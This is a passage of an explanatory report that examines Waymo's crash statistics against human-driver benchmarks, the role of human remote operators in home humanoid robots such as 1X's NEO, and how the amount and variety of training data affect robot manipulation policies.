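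The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for the streets where Waymo drives. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding motorways, or 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 50 million miles in the study period would have produced about 1.1 fatal involvements. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

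The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, which is reasonable for judging the service so far but less informative about the newest version. The company does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for that result to be statistically significant. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, is sceptical of claims such as *The Economist*'s that robotaxis are "almost certainly saving lives". The death figures alone cannot support that claim, so it has to rest on data about less severe crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

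### How often Waymo crashes compared with people

Waymo's comparison covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. The rates measure vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
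| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the human driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, treating the benchmark as exact. The second row represents about 183 crashes against 1,024, which gives a narrower interval of 79–85%. The reduction in serious injuries has not shrunk as the fleet has grown. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles, and the reduction was 94% at about 220 million.

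Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense neighbourhoods. For the any-injury row, it also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

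The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars are added to the human total, but when a Waymo collides with a human driver, only one car is added to Waymo's. The United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

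Teoh and colleagues checked the comparison independently, using a different method. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers report only some of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22% of the 736 crashes met or might have met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

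| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68% lower | 0.25–0.40 |
| Causing injury | 81% lower | 0.11–0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 85% lower | 0.06–0.40 |
| Running into the car in front | 91% lower | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 19% higher | 0.38–3.69 |

If an interval includes 1, the data are consistent with equal rates. The cyclist figure is based on three Waymo crashes and is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. Waymo's own data, which covers more miles, includes 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark.

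Waymo's injury crashes at junctions are down by 96%, from 404 to 15, but its rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. A car has much less control over whether the driver behind is paying attention than over whether it turns across oncoming traffic.

Waymo's estimated crash reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates below those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. In Waymo's own data on injury crashes, San Francisco has one of the largest reductions, 90%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

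The choice of area probably matters too. In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is about 1.5 times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues used, a gap that the correction for unreported crashes can explain by itself. In San Francisco, it is more than five times as high. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. Even against the regional benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about 76% lower.

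### Objections to the human benchmark

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data partly addresses the concern about a low standard. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference, though the study did not compare Waymo with careful drivers specifically.

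Other critics want a comparison with taxi and ride-hail drivers. A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Nessen (2026) explains in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the claim relied on three Waymo crashes, one of which involved the stationary car in San Francisco. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The current version of Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's record encouraging but still asks regulators to require the comparison, which is a sensible request. Waymo says no public source has the necessary crash and mileage data for professional drivers.

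A stronger objection is that a Waymo on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined this effect using crashes from all US robotaxi operators. Someone was hurt in 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers and 28% of driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had people in it. By this estimate, empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between the human and driverless figures.

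Empty seats explain much less of the gap in crash rates. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and deployments in its own cars are down by 95%. Empty seats do not protect pedestrians, but injury crashes involving pedestrians are also down, by 93%.

For years the only detailed analyses came from Waymo or its partners. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended the data but quoted an expert who said the results would be more credible if they came from someone else. The IIHS study has since addressed most of that objection, although it also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

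### Tesla, Chinese fleets and other operators

Nobody can repeat these calculations for Waymo's competitors, because NHTSA collects crash reports from every operator but not mileage. A crash rate can't be calculated without mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out. Among the crashes serious enough for the IIHS sample, 50 involved cars from Cruise, a former General Motors subsidiary, and 10 involved cars from Amazon's Zoox, but those counts don't show which company was safer.

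Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period ended. Its first cars carried an employee who could stop them, so their crash record reflects the employee's attention as well as the software. Tesla also had NHTSA withhold the descriptions of its early crashes from the public. Teoh and colleagues relied on such descriptions to separate real crashes from scrapes. The American reporting order doesn't cover Chinese fleets, such as Baidu's Apollo Go, when they operate in China, so the US data can't show how they compare with Waymo or with human drivers.

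Jang partly avoided the problem of missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, a method that can include every operator but can't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human-driven crashes, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. The second result is less certain because a language model sorted the crashes from written descriptions, and Jang couldn't measure its accuracy on that type.

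In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the robotaxi was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Robotaxis evidently stop in places where people keep moving. Waymos were involved in 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample, so the comparison provides little evidence about smaller fleets.

### Failures that crash rates leave out

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo stopping beside such a bus and then driving around its front while children were getting off. Waymo said that neither the lights nor the stop arm was visible from the car's position. Austin's school district then reported at least 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped buses during the autumn term.

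NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already sent them new software in November, so they did not have to return to a garage. The recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record.

The fix did not end the problem. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The software did much of what its designers wanted by detecting its own uncertainty and stopping the car, but the error came from the remote worker, who was meant to be a safeguard.

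Waymo uses the term "remote assistance" to mean that a person responds to the car's queries about an unusual scene while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. This differs from remote driving, in which a person operates the controls, as with some teleoperated household robots. NHTSA's crash data puts both in one category, and Teoh and colleagues want them separated.

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before moving. So many requests came at once that they piled up,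 and cars waiting in junctions added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly a backlog of requests can form. Suppose 20 workers each answer one request a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 30 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one faces a 15-minute delay. Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively and send fewer requests. It also revised its emergency procedures.

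A car that requests checks less often won't block a junction, but it loses checks that might catch a misread scene. How often a car should request them depends on how many other cars are doing the same, which its own cameras can't show.

Waymo's safety figures include only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police records treat human drivers the same way. The rule is fair for comparing crash rates, but it leaves out school bus and power cut incidents that don't involve a crash, such as when a car passes a school bus without hitting a child or blocks a fire engine.

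Some rare situations end in injury. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its instructions to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, but Teoh and colleagues count the crash among those that shut down a company's whole programme.

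In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, which led to an NTSB investigation. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate covers only the last moments before the collision, and a careful parent who saw children and double-parked cars might already have been driving more slowly.

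### Tests built from rare events

Developers collect or construct examples of rare events because they can't wait for every one to happen on the road. In 2025 Waymo released WOD-E2E, a data set of 4,021 driving segments totaling about 12 hours. The company selected situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a direction such as "turn left", and must predict the path the car should take.

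Researchers usually score such a model by measuring how far its path lies from the recorded driver's. That works badly for rare events, which often have several good solutions. If the driver passed a fallen bicycle on the left, a model that passes it safely on the right scores poorly. Waymo therefore had people rate several possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model whose path stays close to one of these gets that path's rating, and the score drops quickly as its path moves farther away.

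This rater score measures judgement better than distance does, but the car never actually moves, so a model's mistakes do not affect what it sees next. Simulation restores that feedback and greatly reduces the miles needed. If situation k occurs f_k times per mile, and the car crashes in a fraction c_k of its simulated attempts at it, then

crash rate = Σ_k f_k × c_k.

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in a million miles. A developer simulates this 1,000 times, and the car hits the child 20 times. The estimated rate for this situation is therefore two collisions per 100 million miles. Observing 20 such collisions on real roads would take about a billion miles. Simulation avoids that driving, but only if the developer knows how often the situation occurs and simulates it accurately. A total collision rate calculated by adding up such estimates also leaves out collisions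 in any situation the developer didn't list.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried out a testing programme that an independent body could run. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of specific driving abilities and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. The results show that a short test can expose a weak system long before it has driven 275 million miles, though they are not evidence about Waymo's software.

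Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructed human crashes cover only situations in which people crash, so they would not have revealed that hundreds of robotaxis might send queries about the same dark traffic lights at once.

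### Safer on average, but with different mistakes

A fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers on average even if it handles some rare situations worse, because most human crashes have ordinary causes. Robotaxis don't drink, text or fall asleep, and they watch in all directions. These advantages apply on every mile, while situations such as a school bus seen from an awkward angle are rare. If new software prevents 80 of every 100 crashes that people would have had and adds 5 that no person would have had, the fleet has 75% fewer crashes. The people hurt in those 5 crashes may fairly object that a human driver would not have hurt them.

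Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software, so a mistake about the rules for school buses can affect the whole fleet, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding doesn't affect the other drivers in the city. Such failures therefore come in clusters, and a long record without one is less reassuring than the formula for independent miles implies. Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake faster than a city could retrain its human drivers. Waymo could update more than 3,000 cars without recalling any of them to a depot.

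Household robots will share both properties, because a manufacturer will probably run much the same policy in every home. A faulty update could make thousands of robots mishandle the same kind of pan on the same day. A support centre large enough for an ordinary day could be overwhelmed if all the robots needed help with a new type of packaging at once.

The same statistics also apply to household robots. To show with 95% confidence that one injures someone no more than once in 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours without an injury. Published home trials total far fewer hours, though 1,000 robots each working an hour a day would reach 30,000 in a month. The company would have to record both hours and injuries, and regulators could require it to publish both from the start, which NHTSA did not require of robotaxi companies.

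Waymo's success rate on ordinary miles is harder to transfer to household robots. The company maps a city once and uses the map for its whole fleet, whereas each home needs its own map, which becomes outdated when people move the furniture. Roads also have lanes, signs and laws that help a car predict what others will do. Driving is a narrower task, because a car mainly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch them with the right force.

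A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can usually brake and wait for help, although the power cut showed that waiting can cause problems. Stopping is riskier for a robot carrying hot soup or supporting someone on the stairs, because it could injure someone. But most household chores can be done slowly. A robot folding towels can spend 30 seconds asking for help without blocking traffic as a stopped car might.

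## Human remote operation of humanoid and home robots

Many companies employ people to help their robots over the internet when a robot's policy can't complete a task on its own. Since the customer gets a folded shirt with or without this help, a robot's success in a real home is weak evidence of how well its policy works unless the company also reports what people did to help.

### What the remote person does

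Under full remote control, a person, usually wearing a virtual-reality headset, steers the robot's arms and hands for the whole task. The policy does nothing, so a success shows only that the robot's body can do the job when a skilled person controls it. This is still useful because if an operator cannot open a drawer with the robot's gripper, better training data probably won't help. But an audience that doesn't know about the operator will credit the robot with the person's skill.

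The robot works alone until it gets stuck or someone watching sees a mistake coming. That person then takes over, steers it out of trouble and hands back control. Customers see nearly every task finished, so they don't see how much worse the robot performs in the field than in the lab, and the company pays for the labour that makes up the difference. The company's log of takeovers is one of the best records of where a policy fails.

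A person can also guide the robot in speech or text and leave the movements to the policy, as Waymo's remote workers do and as π0.7's coach did with the sweet potato. A video that omits this guidance makes the robot look better at planning than it is.

Some robots are designed for remote operation, rather than relying on it only until they can work autonomously. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) describes a machine that Honda built so that people could do hands-on work from a distance. Because such a robot is meant to have an operator, the operator's presence is weak evidence about how good its policy is.

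### Why 95% autonomy can mean constant help

Companies that publish a figure tend to give the share of time the robot works autonomously. Let T be the robot's total working time in hours, H the time under human control, and K the number of interventions, the moments when a person corrects, takes over or stops the robot. Then

autonomous share A = 1 − H/T, and interventions per hour λ = K/T.

If an average intervention lasts d hours, then H = K × d, so

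λ = (1 − A)/d.

The share of time a robot runs autonomously doesn't, on its own, show how often it needs help. A robot that is autonomous 95% of the time is under human control for three minutes in every hour, which could be one long intervention or many short ones. The last column of the table assumes that interventions occur at random and at a steady rate.

| Average length of an intervention | Interventions per hour at 95% autonomy | Ten-minute chores finished without help |
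|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 18 | 5% |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 37% |
| 1 minute | 3 | 61% |
| 3 minutes | 1 | 85% |

If each intervention lasts 30 seconds, the robot needs a person every ten minutes on average and finishes only 37% of its ten-minute chores alone. That would be its score on a test that counts any trial with an intervention as a failure. A company could still truthfully advertise it as 95% autonomous, because a person intervenes for only 5% of the time.

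Operators' wages depend on how many robots each person can look after. At 95% autonomy the tempting answer is 20. But an operator who joins a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen first has to look around, which takes some time s, so the limit is

N = 1 / [λ × (d + s)].

If an operator needs 30 seconds to look around and another 30 to help, they can handle at most 10 robots, and only if they never rest and no two robots need help at once. If people watch continuously to catch mistakes early, a company may need one person per robot even at 99% autonomy.

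A robot's autonomy percentage also depends on whether idle time counts. Suppose a robot works for four hours a day and an operator controls it for 49 minutes of that time. It is autonomous for 80% of its working time, but counting its 12 idle hours as autonomous raises the figure to 95% of a 16-hour day. Interventions per completed task is a more useful measure for buyers because idle time doesn't affect it.

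### Optimus at Tesla's 2024 event

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests at the company's robotaxi launch near Los Angeles. Bloomberg reported that the robots walked using their own software, but that employees remotely oversaw many of their interactions with guests. The voice from at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Tesla released no figure for how much the robots did without help, so the event is better evidence of what the hardware and its operators can do than of what the robot's policy can do.

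Two years later, Elon Musk blamed the delay in supplying Optimus to customers on the robot's hands and durability, as well as its AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Remote operators can stand in for missing software, but they are still limited by the robot's hands.

### NEO and its remote experts

The robot maker 1X opened orders for a home humanoid called NEO on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers booked 10,000 robots, the company's whole production capacity for the next year, in five days.

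1X was open about using human operators. The Robot Report lists opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights as tasks NEO would do from the first day, while owners could schedule a 1X employee to guide it through any chore it didn't know. This division shows which jobs 1X trusted to its software. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the company's promise that NEO "works autonomously by default", which could be true even if the robot needed an operator for most of the chores people would buy it for.

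Reporters who saw 1X's humanoid robot NEO at work found that it relied heavily on people. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) recounts that Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched NEO put forks in a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold her sweater and fetch water from a fridge, all controlled by a 1X operator in a headset. When the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* tried the robot, it failed to pick something up off the floor and lost its balance, and a person again had to finish the tasks.

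The video reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes, answering the door and putting away dishes, as autonomous. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that everything labelled as AI in the company's launch video was fully autonomous. He hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous" robot in 2026, but said he had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

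Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw a major gap between what NEO could do at the time and the autonomy 1X was promising for 2026. He had not yet seen any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. Humanoids have since done so, including Figure's in its 30-home trial, but those results don't show what NEO can do.

1X later announced that a new world model let NEO generate and carry out actions in countless scenarios. In July 2026 it released a video of new hands that could screw in light bulbs and pick grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites a *WIRED* report that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. The video therefore shows a real advance in what the hands can do, but not how often NEO could do these tasks on its own.

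By the end of April 2026, 1X's Californian factory was in full production, but the first robots were going to its own employees to test at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, though Børnich had promised to get it into homes by the end of the year. Some employees were using spare NEO heads to control their televisions and other devices.

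Up to that point, the public evidence on NEO came from demonstrations and reporters' visits rather than from robots delivered to customers. None of these accounts includes an intervention rate. Even a rate from employees' homes would have to be read with some caution, because people who build a robot know which requests it can handle.

### Weave's laundry and Ultra's parcels

Weave is developing a home robot, and earlier versions already fold laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area. Remote specialists step in when a garment is not going to end up presentable. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes Weave's own account of how the models performed, which compares two versions of π0.6. Both were fine-tuned for the job, but only one version's pretraining data also included Weave's data.

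That version needed 50% fewer interventions per full load of laundry and had 42% fewer episodes in which the robot missed two or more grasps in a row. The scale of the intervention chart stops at 20 per load, so the better version needed at most about 10. At four loads a week, a family's robot might still need dozens of interventions.

An intervention count per load is much more useful than a video, but it depends partly on the specialists. A specialist who lets the robot try again will record fewer interventions than one who takes over as soon as a sleeve is crooked. Weave could check for this by having the same specialists work without knowing which model they are helping, as RoboArena's evaluators do.

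Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, reported that π0.6 worked at 96.4% autonomy during one recorded shift. If the shift lasted eight hours and the figure is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes. At 20 seconds per intervention, that would be about 52 interventions, or one every nine minutes. The service can be worth paying for at that rate because the operators make sure that customers get the right orders. However, the company chose which shift to show, and others may have gone worse.

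Neither deployment is in a home. A laundromat robot handles many kinds of clothing but works at the same table every day, so Weave's rate probably understates how much help its robots would need in people's homes.

### Household pilots in China

The Chinese company GigaAI began testing its S1 humanoid in a block of flats in Wuhan on 31 May 2026. *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* (房, 龙 and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot sorting and folding clothes, putting away dishes, tidying kitchens and carrying things between rooms. GigaAI planned to place robots with residents in batches from the third quarter. The reporters thought this might be the world's first large-scale deployment of general-purpose humanoids in homes.

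房 and colleagues don't mention remote operators and give no success or intervention rate, so the S1 might work entirely alone or might need a person to step in every few minutes. The list of chores is evidence that the robot has done each of them at least once in a real flat. The reporters write that there is a long way to go from one community to thousands of different households.

Two Chinese authorities want companies to have deployed on the order of ten thousand humanoids and similar robots by the end of 2026. Because the target is based on the number of robots in use, companies have little reason to report how much human help each one needs. Remote operators could also make the target easier to meet.

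Other Chinese companies are avoiding chores for now. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes Qiyuan Robotics' Q1, an 88-centimetre, 15-kilogram robot for companionship, entertainment and AI development. Such a robot may need few operators because it attempts few tasks that require one, so a low intervention rate would not show that it does housework better than NEO.

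### Companies that claim full autonomy

Figure is the clearest example of a company that says its robots act without remote control. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked how robot makers had labelled ten of their own videos. The three that claimed autonomy outright were all Figure's. One from AgiBot was partly labelled, and five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no statement either way. (Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X.)

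Unitree had labeled a September post "Fully Autonomous" but did not put that label on the launch post for its H2-X robot, which drew 14.7 million impressions on X. Token Runner could not establish whether an operator controlled the robot in the launch video, and the missing label doesn't prove that one did. Viewers are likely to assume autonomy unless told otherwise, so leaving out a label can mislead them as much as a false one.

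Even an accurate label on a video covers only the footage shown, and a company can film twenty attempts and publish the best one. Figure's 30-home trial is stronger evidence than its labelled videos because Figure also counted the failures. Figure ran and scored the trial itself, so an outside observer could still strengthen the evidence by confirming that nobody was helping the robots.

### What operators make possible

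The strongest practical argument for remote operators is that they let a company offer a service before its policy is ready. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reports that a woman in San Francisco tried Tau Robotics' humanoid housekeeper, which a person was controlling remotely, and thought it did a solid job. The service costs $30 an hour, roughly what a human cleaner might charge. The company learned that its hardware could do the work.

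A cheap robot subscription can't stay profitable for long if human operators do all the work remotely. The blog Live in the Future estimated 1X's operator costs, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. At that wage, a $499 monthly subscription would cover 49 minutes of operator time per robot per day. If each of 100,000 robots needed an hour a day, wages would come to $730 million a year, compared with $599 million in subscription revenue.

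Even that estimate is generous, because at 49 minutes operators' wages would use up the entire subscription, leaving nothing to cover NEO's $20,000 purchase price, which equals 40 months of payments. The blog's figure of 12,500 full-time operators for 100,000 robots assumes that everyone works seven days a week. With five-day weeks, the company would need 17,500. Adding robots doesn't solve the problem, because the wage bill grows with the fleet unless each robot needs less help.

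Operators also produce training data. Børnich told reporters that 1X could not improve the product without customers' data. A remote session in a customer's kitchen yields a demonstration on the robot the policy controls, in the kind of place where the policy has to work. Companies can also learn from takeovers, since each one marks a situation where the policy needed help.

This argument is weaker than it was when 1X opened orders, because developers have found other ways to record real homes. 房 and colleagues describe a robotics centre in Zhejiang that plans to gather 600,000 hours of data in 2026 from people who wear lightweight sensors while they do housework. Figure pays people to film themselves. Developers can use such recordings to train a policy on thousands of kitchens without putting a remotely controlled robot in any of them, but they still have to send a particular robot into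 homes to learn what it gets wrong.

Some companies also defend remote operation on safety grounds. The head of Zeroth, another maker of home robots, told *The Verge* that it would be necessary for safety in homes. A remote operator can stop a robot that is about to put a metal pan in a microwave, but whether they can prevent faster accidents depends on the delay.

### Privacy, delay and working conditions

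An operator who uses a robot to load a dishwasher remotely also sees the kitchen and anyone in it through the robot's cameras. 1X says operators connect only with the owner's permission and at an agreed time. Owners can declare rooms off limits and have the software blur people, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session. These controls mostly protect the person with the app. A visitor or a child may not know what the light means.

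房 and colleagues quote Chen Yingying, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who recommends that robots process all data on board so that it never leaves the home. NEO has a chip that can run its AI locally. But a remote expert needs to see images from the robot to help, so owners whose robots often need help can't keep all their data at home. A more capable policy would need less remote help, which would lower costs and also improve privacy if the company stopped collecting recordings to train later policies.

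Delay is a much bigger problem when an operator controls the robot's movements directly than when the operator gives spoken guidance and the policy on the robot controls them. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds for an image to reach the operator and a command to return. A robot's hand moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. Moving more slowly shortens this distance, and Merritt (2025) notes in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO moves slowly.

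The Wall Street Journal's test of NEO provides little evidence about this problem because the operator was in another room of the same building, where the connection was probably much better than one between a support centre and a customer's home Wi-Fi.

The work can be monotonous. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee to produce training data. Takeover work is more varied but more fragmented. An operator responsible for ten robots that each need help six times an hour would have to make sense of a new scene every minute.

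Ultra says better models have reduced fatigue among its remote team. If each robot needs help half as often, the company can either leave its operators with less work or assign each of them twice as many robots. Its autonomy figure would be the same in both cases, so assessing working conditions also requires knowing how many robots each operator handles.

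## How the amount and variety of training data change the gap

Developers are recording people at work in thousands of homes because they expect the data to make robots more reliable in unfamiliar homes. Researchers test this by training the same kind of policy on different sets of data and comparing the results on one fixed test. Black and colleagues did this by varying the number of homes in π0.5's training data.

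### More places or more demonstrations?

Lin and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of this kind, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on a physical robot arm. In one main task, the robot picked up a capped bottle, tilted it over a mug and set it on a coaster. In the other, it picked up a computer mouse and put it on a mouse pad.

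Each policy learned a single task, with a different object in each training place. The researchers then moved the robot to eight unfamiliar places and gave each policy 40 trials there, scoring them without knowing which policy was running. The table shows average progress scores, from 0 to 1, with new objects in these new places.

| Training places | Bottle task | Mouse task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
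| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, going from 800 to 6,400 demonstrations changed the bottle score from 0.78 to 0.73 and the mouse score from 0.66 to 0.63. Spreading the demonstrations across more places helped far more. About 225 mouse demonstrations from two places gave a score of 0.15, while the same number from 32 places gave 0.70.

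Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and recording about 50 demonstrations in each one, using a single object. They tried this on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places.

The scores roughly follow a power law,

1 − S = β × N^(−α),

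where S is the score, N is the number of training places or objects, and β and α are fitted to the data. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and α is its steepness. Each doubling of N removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. For the mouse task with new places and objects, α is about 0.68, so a doubling removes about 38%. Across both tasks, and whether the objects, the places or both were new, α ranges from about 0.47 to 0.84, which corresponds to 28–44% per doubling.

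### A case where 100,000 demonstrations did not help

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result in simulation. The researchers put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's Cube, a mug and a marker on a table and told a robot arm which one to grasp. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, on demonstrations from an automated expert. They then repeated the experiment with progressively larger starting areas for each object. The table gives results in percent over 100 trials.

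| Where objects could start | Demonstrations | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regions of 4 × 6 cm | About as many as in LIBERO | 90 | 98 |
| Separate regions of 8 × 12 cm | 1,000 | 42 | 54 |
| Separate regions of 12 × 16 cm | 5,000 | 48 | 55 |
| Anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm area | 10,000 | 2 | 12 |
| Anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm area | 100,000 | 1 | 10 |

With objects anywhere on the table, ten times as much data made no difference to SmolVLA. π0.5 improved only from 4% to 6%.

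In another test, each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two only at test time. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of trials with familiar pairings of object and region and in none with new pairings. It ended up within 5 cm of the right object in 100% of trials with familiar pairings and 2% of those with new ones. It had evidently learned where each object usually was, like the LIBERO policies that reached for an object's old position.

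Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can grasp but fail to connect the instruction to the right object. The test with new pairings supports this well, but the results with fully random placement fit it less well. SmolVLA rarely grasped anything in that setting, and it succeeded in just 15% of trials even when the researchers left only one object on the table. It should have done far better in those trials if its only difficulty had been choosing the object.

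### Why both results can hold

Random positions alone do not explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues' bottles and mice could also start anywhere within the robot's reach. But their robot only had to look for one kind of object. It had to use a familiar skill in a new room, whereas SmolVLA had to find whichever of five objects the instruction named on a familiar table. All 100,000 of SmolVLA's demonstrations used that table and those five objects, so they added new positions but no new places or objects.

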